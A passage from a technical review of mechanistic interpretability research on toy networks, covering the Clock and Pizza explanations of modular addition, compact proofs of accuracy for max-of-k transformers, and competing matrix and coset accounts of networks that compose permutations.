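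As evidence, they fitted waves to the pre-activations of neurons in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Nearly all first-layer neurons were close to what they call a simple neuron, whose pre-activation is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with these fitted waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, fitting the layers after the first also required waves in a + b.

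McCracken and colleagues also prove that simple neurons with ReLU are active only on approximate cosets. The theorem adds little to the finding that the neurons follow waves. The definition of an approximate coset lets k₁ and k₂ be as large as the modulus, so the coset can include every number, and they acknowledge that any sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem.

The experiment with modulus 66 is better evidence for a link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Since 66 = 2 × 3 × 11, some frequencies correspond to exact cosets, and networks of every type learned these frequencies more often than others. That preference doesn't follow from the networks' use of waves by itself.

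### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies the template requires. They assume that a network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so that the logit for each candidate is a sum of m Clock terms. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm if:

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

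For p = 113, a success probability ρ of 0.5 and a margin parameter δ of 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.45/2.45, or about 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. Raising ρ to 0.95 increases the requirement to six. The right-hand side depends on the logarithm of p, so a modulus ten times as large also requires six frequencies at ρ = 0.5.

Four is close to the three to five key frequencies in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, but the agreement depends on the choice of δ. With equal weights, the five frequencies of the modulo-113 network give the correct answer a lead of about 2.4, which corresponds to a δ of 0.48. The formula gives 11 random frequencies as sufficient for an even chance of reaching that δ, but a trained network can reach it with fewer if its frequencies complement one another well.

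The logarithmic growth in the number of learned frequencies is easier to test than the exact number. In MLPs and in transformers with constant or ordinary attention, the number rose roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the modulus was prime or composite.

McCracken and colleagues also help explain why the modulo-113 transformer used five frequencies when the theorem of Morwani and colleagues favours all 56. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every frequency. Adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful, though the researchers don't know why.

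### Discs and doughnuts

In December 2025, an overlapping group of researchers challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim that transformers with constant attention and those with ordinary attention "implement the same algorithm".

They examine all the neurons of one frequency together. Suppose each is a simple neuron with pre-activation cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t), where s and t are the offsets of its two waves. If s = t, the identity for the cosine of a sum turns this into:

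(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos(s) − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin(s)

Only two quantities in this expression depend on the inputs, and they are the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint, apart from a factor of 2. The neurons' joint pre-activations for all input pairs therefore form a flat disc, however many neurons there are.

If s and t vary independently, the pre-activations depend separately on cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These describe one circle for a and another for b, and together the two circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the circles' coordinates projects the torus onto the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard the torus and the disc as members of one family.

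They then downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and looked for the directions in which the pre-activations varied most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance at the frequency examined, and the points formed a disc, so even the Clock network had the shape that the name "Pizza" describes. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four directions.

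To check whether these examples were typical, they trained 703 networks of each of four types, 2,812 in total: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, MLPs that add the embeddings, and MLPs that concatenate them. (One sentence in the main text suggests that 703 is the total, but two appendices give it as the number per type.)

For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. If the offsets s and t are equal, this pair lies on or near the diagonal a = b. In the adding MLPs, the pairs lay on the diagonal. In both types of transformer, they clustered near it with some spread, and in the side-by-side MLPs they were scattered widely.

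Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared these distributions using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.03 between the two types of transformer, a small but statistically significant difference. Between the transformers and the side-by-side MLPs, it was 0.20 for one type of transformer and 0.17 for the other.

From the theorem and these statistics, they conclude that the Clock circuit is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice".

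### Testing the claim against the Clock

The theorem contributes little to this conclusion. It assumes simple neurons, whose pre-activations contain no products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Without such products, the pre-activations can't contain cos(w(a + b)), so the assumption already excludes a Clock at this point in the network. The conclusion depends mainly on the measurements of the input to the first layer of ReLU neurons.

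Nanda and colleagues made their main claims about later stages, namely the neurons' combined outputs and the logits. They concluded that ReLU neurons form the products for three of the five key frequencies. If so, one would expect a disc in the pre-activations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast their simple neurons with the more complicated formulas that Nanda and colleagues fitted to neurons, but those formulas describe the neurons' outputs, while the simple-neuron formula describes their inputs.

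The discs partly contradict the version of the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where attention performs the multiplication and passes the angle sum to the MLP. Two heads in the modulo-113 network did form products, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some neurons in ordinary-attention networks whose pre-activations had a Clock-like term in a + b alongside the simple waves. They describe attention as a weak non-linearity, which is a fair summary of both results.

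The remaining 1 percent of variance may also matter. If the pre-activations formed a perfect disc, nearly opposite inputs would land close to its centre, and a network using only one circle would be less accurate on them. Yet the accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' Clock network on one circle did not depend on a − b. Something must carry the missing information, and it could be a small departure from the disc or a product formed by attention. Measuring how much variance the disc explains can't show whether the remainder matters. An analyst would have to remove everything except the disc and see which pairs the network then gets wrong.

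Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also retested the two measures from 2023, this time calculating gradient symmetricity for every combination of a, b and c. Some networks with ordinary attention scored like those with constant attention, so neither measure always separates the two types. The researchers suggest that distance irrelevance depends partly on how well a network's frequencies complement one another. In the p = 7 table, for example, each frequency's contribution to the correct logit depends heavily on a − b, but the three contributions add up to the same correct logit for every pair of different numbers.

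But the two types of transformer still differed in the retest. The distance between their distributions was 0.77 for average gradient symmetricity, which the paper's table labels an "extremely strong difference", and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Both types also differed greatly from the adding MLPs, although the main text describes all three as nearly the same. The networks are similar in where their neurons are most active, but they respond differently to small changes in the inputs.

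Clock-like logits, at least, occur in practice. In the side-by-side MLPs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found little dependence on a − b and an output close to a true circle. Sager and colleagues trained similar MLPs modulo 31, with two hidden layers and no attention, and measured distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run of the three training methods they examined most closely. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for artificial Pizza logits.

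However, these networks don't follow the Clock algorithm exactly. In the standard version, the Clock formula explained only 57 percent of the variance in the logits, although the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every unseen pair. The networks also show that attention isn't needed to produce logits that ignore a − b.

The Clock therefore still describes the modulo-113 network's output and the quantities its ReLU neurons jointly compute. It describes the input those neurons receive from attention less well, and Zhong and colleagues were probably wrong to treat attention as the source of the multiplication in networks like that one. The difference between their two types of network seems real, but it is a matter of degree.

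### When two networks run the same algorithm

The dispute is partly about what "algorithm" means. Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. used the word for the computation at a single frequency, where averaging two points is a different procedure from adding two angles. McCracken et al. use it for the strategy of the whole network, and at that level both procedures carry out the same template. Zhong et al.'s claim that two networks use different algorithms is therefore compatible with McCracken et al.'s claim that they use the same one.

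McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at the top of Marr's three levels, which concerns the problem a system solves. Clock and Pizza differ at the middle level, which concerns the procedure. Solving the same problem is weak support for universality, because every network that adds correctly does so. But the shared solution also rules out some procedures, such as a lookup table or ordinary subtraction, so it might be fairer to place it near the top of the middle level.

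Networks can also differ at a finer level than the Clock and the Pizza do. When Sager and colleagues changed how strongly training adjusted each neuron, the effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256. They still call it the same algorithm because the networks computed the sum with waves in both cases.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, formally define two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Whether two explanations are equivalent depends on which internal quantities they include, and they argue that defining "algorithm" without making such a choice leads to pathological results.

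Under this criterion, an explanation that mentions only waves and summed scores would cover both the Clock and the Pizza. An explanation that specifies a midpoint inside the circle would cover the Pizza but not a network that computes the angle sum directly.

Sun and Toneva also developed a test that compares networks' internal activations without first explaining either network. They tried it on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four of the programs sorted the list in different ways, and two counted the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Algorithms can therefore be more or less similar, and describing them this way suits modular addition better than deciding whether networks use one algorithm or two.

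The right level of description depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The shared template is enough to predict that a new network will use a few frequencies and that their number will grow slowly with the modulus. But it isn't enough to predict which input pairs the network will get wrong when only one circle is left, because that depends on whether the network averages points or adds angles.

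## Proving that an explanation accounts for the network

Explained variance could not reliably distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, and the ablations of the modulo-113 network did not show how its ReLU neurons multiply. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. An analyst who understands how a network reaches its answers should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input.

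Such a proof has two parts. One is a program that reads the network's weights and returns a number, such as 95 percent. The other is a mathematical argument, which the analyst writes once, that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Because the argument is short compared with the program's calculations, the proof's length is measured by the amount of computation the program uses, not counting the work of finding the explanation.

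The researchers grade a proof by its tightness, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy, and by the number of arithmetic operations it requires. Testing every input gives a perfectly tight bound but requires a very large number of operations. Guaranteeing only that the accuracy is at least zero requires none. Someone who doesn't understand the network can test half the inputs, count the rest as wrong, and guarantee up to 50 percent accuracy with half the operations. An explanation has to improve on this trade-off, which Gross described as the baseline in an interview with Filan (2025) in *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP.

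### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 10, 37, 40, 12, the number 40 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as 37, and nearly 98 percent of the total.

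One of the proofs uses this structure to avoid testing every sequence. It keeps the largest number, 40, and the last number, 12, because the network gives its output at the last position. Whether 40 beats a given wrong candidate depends on the sign of a sum with one term from each position. Suppose 37 contributes more in the wrong candidate's favour than 10 does. Replacing the 10 with a second 37 then makes the sum less favourable to 40. If 10 contributes more, replacing the 37 with a second 10 has the same effect. So if the network outputs 40 for both 37, 37, 40, 12 and 10, 10, 40, 12, it must also output 40 for the original sequence.

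The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the program assumes the worst order. This leaves fewer than 64³ (262,144) combinations of a largest, a last and a third number, with a few cases for how often the third number occurs. If a combination fails, the program counts the sequences that depend on it as wrong.

This proof guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy on average and takes about 2²⁵ operations. Testing every sequence takes about 2⁴⁷, or four million times as many, and the difference grows with longer sequences. For 20 numbers, exhaustive testing would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, while the same proof strategy took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy. The researchers checked the 20-number version and three other variants of the task on another 604 networks.

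### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: exhaustive testing, the three-number proof, and 100 others that use more of the explanation to avoid looking at three numbers together. The table gives some of the average results for four-number sequences.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
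| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without a correction for shared numbers | 34.9% | 2²¹ |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the route that bypasses attention | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Bound the attention scores without multiplying out their matrices | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

The correction in the fourth row fixes a problem with taking the worst case of two quantities separately. Suppose one quantity is 5 when the largest number in the sequence is 20 and 1 when it is 30, while the other is 1 when the largest number is 20 and 5 when it is 30. Their sum is always 6, but adding their separate minimums gives 2, because the minimums come from different sequences. The correction moves the part that depends on the largest number from one quantity to the other before taking the minimums.

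The last four strategies take about the same amount of compute because all of them still multiply out the matrices for the copying step. The researchers found no way to bound that step with less compute, and they attribute this partly to not understanding how the network implements it.

Across all the strategies, the proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues argue that each extra piece of explanation lets the program skip some calculation, but because the explanation is only approximately true, the program must allow for the worst possible difference between it and the network. A fairer test of whether faithful explanations give tighter bounds is to compare networks under the same strategy. Some strategies approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, the size of the number attended to, and these gave tighter bounds for networks whose scores were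 closer to that pattern. In the clearest case, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound, which supports the link, though not very strongly.

### How small errors compound

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In the product, the size pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so the explanation leaves out almost nothing. But computing this product takes operations that the analyst wants to save, so she can instead simplify each matrix separately and bound what is left over.

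Each leftover is small and looks random. Suppose every entry is 0.1 or −0.1, and each multiplication sums over the network's 32 dimensions. An entry of the final product is then a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms, each of size 0.0001. The total is typically about 0.018 if the signs are random, but 3.28, or 181 times as large, if they all agree. The analyst has to allow for the larger total unless she can rule it out with little computation.

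In the real networks, the worst-case error from simplifying the matrices separately was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee became worthless. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise and consider it a key obstacle to their method.

### The ReLU layer as an integral

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP. Yip and colleagues tried to explain the MLP in Pizza-type transformers that add modulo 59 with constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons. Each neuron again has one main frequency, and the offset of its output wave is almost exactly twice that of its input wave. Gromov's condition requires this doubling when a and b have the same offset.

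If the input offset is φ, the neuron's pre-activation is, up to a constant factor:

½(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + 2φ). If the neurons' offsets are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their contributions approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ

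The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) doesn't depend on φ. If it is positive, it can move outside the ReLU. If it is negative, the ReLU keeps the opposite half of the wave, which has the same effect as adding half a turn to φ. The output weight depends on 2φ, so that half turn becomes a full turn and leaves the weight unchanged. The factor outside the integral is therefore |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in both cases.

Now let θ = w(a + b)/2 + φ, the angle measured from the peak of the wave. The output weight becomes:

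cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)) = cos(2θ) cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin(2θ) sin(w(a + b − c))

Since ReLU(cos θ) has the same value at θ and −θ while sin(2θ) changes sign, the sine part integrates to zero. In the cosine part, cos(w(a + b − c)) is constant and can also move outside. Only one integral is left, and the ReLU makes it zero except between −π/2 and π/2:

∫ cos θ cos(2θ) dθ = ½ ∫ (cos θ + cos(3θ)) dθ = ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3

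Together, the neurons therefore produce approximately (2/3)|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Pizza logit multiplied by 2/3. This step now follows from the weights, whereas earlier work had only fitted it to activations.

The derivation also explains the results of the experiment in which He and colleagues replaced ReLU in a trained network that follows the same doubling rule. Replacing ReLU changes only the last integral. The network stayed accurate with the absolute value, for which the integral is 4/3, and with the square, for which it is π/2. It failed with the cube and when the nonlinearity was removed, and in both cases the integral is zero.

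### Why more neurons mean a smaller error

A real layer has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles under the curve, one per neuron. Each neuron's offset determines where the layer samples the curve, and the size of its weights determines the rectangle's width.

The slope of the curve is never more than 2. A rectangle of width Δ centred on its offset therefore misses the true area by at most Δ²/2. With n equal rectangles around the circle, each has width 2π/n, and the total error is at most 2π²/n. This limit holds for every a, b and c. For a = b = c = 0, where the exact integral is 0.667, evenly spaced neurons give these results:

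| Neurons | Sum of rectangles | Actual error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.785 | 0.119 | 2.47 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.027 | 1.23 |
| 32 | 0.673 | 0.006 | 0.62 |

Doubling the number of neurons halves the proven limit on the error but cuts the actual error by more than three quarters. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, so their errors partly cancel, and the slope argument doesn't account for this.

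The trained network shows the same gap between measured error and proven limit. At frequency 12, neighbouring offsets are about 3 degrees apart on average, but the spacing is uneven. Across the four key frequencies, Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3 to 5 percent of the integral's average size, while their proven limits were between 48 and 70 percent. These limits are still informative, because predicting an output of zero would give an error of 100 percent. Computing the limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, whereas a direct check runs every neuron on all 3,481 input pairs.

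These limits apply to the MLP's output and do not guarantee the network's accuracy. They also cover only the absolute-value half of ReLU. The other half is linear, so the analyst can tabulate its effects exactly.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, most of which fit the explanation at least partly. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Of these 100 networks, 78 followed the doubling rule closely at every key frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spread offsets.

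The integral also did not fully explain the main network, whose logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98 percent of the variance explained against 86 percent. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. On its own, the second wave contributes a multiple of −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are almost opposite on the circle, the Pizza factor is close to zero but −cos(w(a − b)) is close to 1, so the second wave supports the correct answer where the main wave is weak.

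Zhong and colleagues had found that removing the companion circles with doubled angles barely lowered accuracy. The two findings are compatible, because the second wave can increase the correct answer's margin over the others even on input pairs the network would get right without it.

### What proofs and ablations each catch

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation. The analyst has to allow for the unexplained part of the network taking whichever values would do the most damage, instead of replacing it with zero or its average.

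When the researchers removed the effect of position from the attention scores, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. The effect is irrelevant by this measure, but a proof still has to bound it, because it isn't exactly zero and might matter on some sequence.

Averages can hide such rare failures. The copying step in these networks is reliable only for numbers above about 6, and Gross told Filan that the networks tend to do badly when the largest number is very small. Sequences containing only such small numbers make up little more than 0.01 percent of the total, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none. An explanation can also reproduce the average performance while overstating a component's effect on some inputs and understating it on others, because the errors cancel.

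Gross also objected that under ablation tests that measure only faithfulness, the whole network counts as a perfect explanation of itself. Measuring how much computation a proof requires solves this problem, because using the whole network as the explanation saves no computation.

A proof of accuracy can succeed even when the explanation behind it is vague. The three-number proof needs far less computation than exhaustive testing, but according to Gross, this reduction requires only the insight that the network gets its answer by attending to a single number. An interchange test, in which the analyst predicts how swapping activations will change the answer, can require a more detailed explanation. Ablations also remain useful for networks where nobody can prove a meaningful bound. In modular addition, a computer can check the network's accuracy on every pair, so a proof is useful only for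 measuring how much of the network's behavior the explanation accounts for.

### Missing understanding or missing technique

A loose bound could mean that the explanation is incomplete, or only that nobody has found a good way to prove it. The correction for shared numbers lends some support to the second possibility, because it doubled the guarantee from 35 to 70 percent with about the same amount of computation and no change to the network. However, the researchers knew to apply it because they had already worked out which quantities hardly vary.

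Gross and colleagues reply that the challenges in writing proofs come from not fully understanding the networks. Gross told Filan that every time he got stuck shortening a proof, he discovered something he had not understood. He gave the example of the rectangles in modular addition, where the researchers know which offsets the network uses but not why the errors at those offsets cancel so well.

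This reply is convincing for the rectangles, where there may well be a pattern to find, but weaker for structureless noise. Gross said that checking with little computation whether many random-looking directions are nearly at right angles may require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He and his co-authors also speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't compound. If they are right, a loose bound does not necessarily mean that understanding of the algorithm is incomplete.

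The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove. For instance, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, although treating the digits as random gives a sensible estimate of one in ten for each. ARC therefore wants to estimate a network's behaviour by assuming it has no hidden structure until someone finds some.

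Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a transformer that picks the largest of ten numbers. He treated several internal quantities as independent and estimated that the network gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.99992. The measured value was 0.99990. An estimate can be much closer than a proven bound, such as the 91.4 percent accuracy that the three-number proof guaranteed for similar networks. But an estimate can also overstate performance. When Wu added random noise to the weights, his estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high.

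### Attempts beyond small tasks

Since 2025, researchers have used compact proofs to compare explanations and to look for gaps in them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Researchers have also used proof bounds to help compare explanations of networks that compose permutations.

A practical obstacle is the need to write a new proof for every task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single set of features. The proof first treats the features as if they passed through each layer independently, then bounds the error from ignoring their interactions. Each layer's error also carries over to the next layer, which may magnify it. If each layer could triple an error, four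 layers could make it 81 times as large.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but not for the whole model. The more useful result so far is a measure of how strongly features interact at each neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 percent of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60 percent, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activations almost as well.

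*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that search image networks for circuits and prove that each circuit agrees with the full network on every input in a continuous region. An analyst still has to work out what the circuit computes.

Gross told Filan that he does not expect meaningful compact proofs for large models as developers train them today. He thinks they might be possible for very high-stakes uses, if developers are willing to change the model to fit the parts of the explanation they already have.

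## Networks that compose permutations

In 2023, two research teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about the algorithm it learned. The task was to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a fixed number of items. The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output xy, the single permutation that has the same effect as applying y and then x. Five items have 120 permutations, so there are 120 possible answers and 14,400 input pairs.

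### Permutations as a group

Suppose y swaps the items in the first two places, and x swaps the items in the first and last places. Starting from ABC, y gives BAC, and x then gives CAB. If x is applied first, it gives CBA, and y then gives BCA. The order of the inputs therefore matters, unlike in addition.

The six permutations of three items form a group under composition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, where (xy)z always equals x(yz). One element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and each element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 also form a group under addition modulo p.

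A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. If we name each permutation by what it does to ABC, then ABC and BAC form a subgroup, because they are the only two permutations that leave the last item in place. Applying these two after each of the six permutations sorts the six into pairs by which item ends up last: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, CAB} and {BCA, CBA}. Applying them before each permutation sorts the six into pairs by where C ends up: {ABC, BAC}, {ACB, BCA} and {CAB, CBA}. All of these pairs are cosets of the subgroup. The even permutations, which are made of an even number of swaps, form another subgroup. Its two cosets are the even permutations and the odd permutations.

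### Permutations as matrices

A representation assigns a square matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. In the example above, y has the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and x has the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Multiplying x's matrix by y's gives the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which turns the column A, B, C into C, A, B.

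These 3 × 3 matrices contain a redundant part, since none of them changes a column of three equal numbers. Removing that part leaves a representation by 2 × 2 matrices, which is called irreducible because it can't be broken down any further. The same procedure for five items gives 4 × 4 matrices, known as the standard representation. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. In modular addition, each frequency has its own irreducible representation, which assigns each number n a rotation by the angle wn. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles, as in the Clock algorithm.

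The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. For the 3 × 3 matrices above, it equals the number of items that stay in place, which is three if nothing moves, one for a swap, and zero if all three items move. In any representation, the element that changes nothing has the largest trace.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network stores a matrix for each permutation, multiplies the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of its two inputs, and scores each candidate answer z by the trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z. If z is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, so the trace is as large as possible. For modular addition, this score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock logit.

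The main network had no attention heads. It had separate embeddings for x and y, followed by a layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and it grokked after training on 40 percent of the pairs. It used two representations, sign and standard, whose traces explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. Using only this approximation reduced the loss by 70 percent. Entries of the two representations' matrices also accounted for almost all the variation in the input weights.

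Chughtai and colleagues recovered the 4 × 4 matrix representing the answer from weighted sums of neuron activations, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. Removing these sums raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 of a random guess. Replacing the neurons with exact matrix entries instead lowered the loss to 7.0 × 10⁻⁷.

For the sign representation, they could follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. If s and t are the signs of x and y, the network computes:

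ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

The researchers had no comparable account of how the neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices, and only expected the method to be similar. The matrix for the answer explained just 11 percent of the variance in the neurons assigned to the standard representation. Most of the remaining variance depended on x alone or y alone.

They also trained 50 networks from different random starts. Most learned two representations, typically sign and standard, but some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional one. After testing seven groups, they concluded that networks share a general algorithm, but that which representations each network learns is somewhat arbitrary. They called this weak universality. Under strong universality, every network would form the same features and circuits.

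Multiplying each matrix in the standard representation by the sign of its permutation gives another representation of the same size. The networks learned this sign version less often than the standard one, which puzzled the researchers because the sign version performs better for a given total size of the weights.

### Testing where an item ends up

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design to compose permutations of five items, and another 100 for six items. They noticed that each input's contribution to a neuron's pre-activation took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To measure this, they summed the variance within each coset and divided by the total variance. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2 percent of neurons, and below one millionth for the vast majority of those.

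In one example, a neuron tests whether the fifth item, E, ends up in first place. Suppose y moves E to place i, and x then moves the item in place j to first place. E ends up first only if i = j. The table shows what each input adds to the pre-activation.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for x, if it moves the item in this place to first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
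| Value for y, if it moves E to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each value applies to a coset of 24 permutations. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero only if E ends up first. For example, if y turns ABCDE into CEABD, E is in place 2 and y contributes −2. If x then moves the item in place 2 to the front, it contributes 2, and the total is zero. If x instead moves the item in place 4 to the front, it contributes −2, so the total is −4 and B ends up first.

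ReLU turns that −4 into zero, so this neuron's output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. A partner neuron with the opposite signs outputs 4 in the second case. Together, the two neurons compute the absolute value of 2(i − j), which is positive whenever E is not first. The output weights then favour the answers that do not put E first.

There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of an item and a place. None counts against the correct answer. Every wrong answer puts at least two items in the wrong place, so at least two tests count against it.

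Stander and colleagues also found neurons for several other subgroups, and every network had neurons that tracked the sign. When they removed all neurons with a ratio of 1 or more, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks and fell to 98 and 99 percent in the other two.

### Why both explanations fit

The results of the 25 coset tests, written as ones and zeros, are the entries of the 5 × 5 matrix of the correct answer. For example, the entry in row 1 and column 5 is 1 if E ends up first and 0 otherwise. An analyst could therefore recover this matrix from a network that only tests where items end up and never multiplies two matrices.

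The scores also match. If a candidate loses one point for each test that counts against it, it loses one point for every item it puts in the wrong place. The trace of the 5 × 5 matrix for xyz⁻¹ counts the items the candidate puts in the right place, so the two scores differ only by a constant. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between traces and the number of cosets that two permutations share.

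Chughtai and colleagues' excellent fit therefore shows that the network has information equivalent to the answer's matrix, but not that it got this information by multiplying matrices. Their ablations can't settle the question either, because removing the matrix entries from the activations also removes the test results.

Stander and colleagues offered some evidence that favours cosets. The output weights of neurons that tested for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were different but of the same type, such as the subgroup that fixes the first item and the subgroup that fixes the second. They also altered the networks to see whether performance changed as expected under the coset algorithm.

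Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so those networks can't use the coset algorithm. The table shows accuracy after each intervention.

| Intervention | Permutations of five items | Addition modulo 53 |
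|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Stander and colleagues had singled out the absolute-value result because the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. But the loss also fell in the modulo-53 networks. Wu and colleagues explain that only the absolute-value half of ReLU contributes to the answer. Switching to the absolute value roughly doubles this contribution, which makes an accurate network more confident.

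The success of the interventions is weak evidence for the coset explanation, because networks that use a different algorithm respond to them in the same way. If the interventions had failed, they could have refuted the explanation.

### How the neurons work together

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed: a set of points that the representation's matrices permute, which they call a ρ-set. For permutations of three items, the points can be drawn as the corners of an equilateral triangle, with each corner standing for one of the three places. Each 2 × 2 matrix rotates or reflects the triangle so that every corner lands where a corner was. For five items, the standard representation similarly permutes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

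Each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, u and v, and tests whether the correct answer moves v to u. All the neurons in the circuit measure the corners' positions along the same direction d. The neuron for u and v has the pre-activation

d · ρ(x⁻¹)u − d · ρ(y)v

and its output weight for candidate z is −u · ρ(z)v. The pre-activation is zero if x⁻¹ moves u to the same corner as y moves v, which means that xy moves v to u. This is a coset test, and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the earlier example could be the positions of five points along d.

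Suppose the triangle's corners 1, 2 and 3 have positions 1, 0 and −1 along d, and neither x nor y moves anything. Three of the nine neurons fire:

| Neuron tests whether the answer moves | Output |
|---|---|
| corner 2 to corner 1 | 1 |
| corner 3 to corner 1 | 2 |
| corner 3 to corner 2 | 1 |

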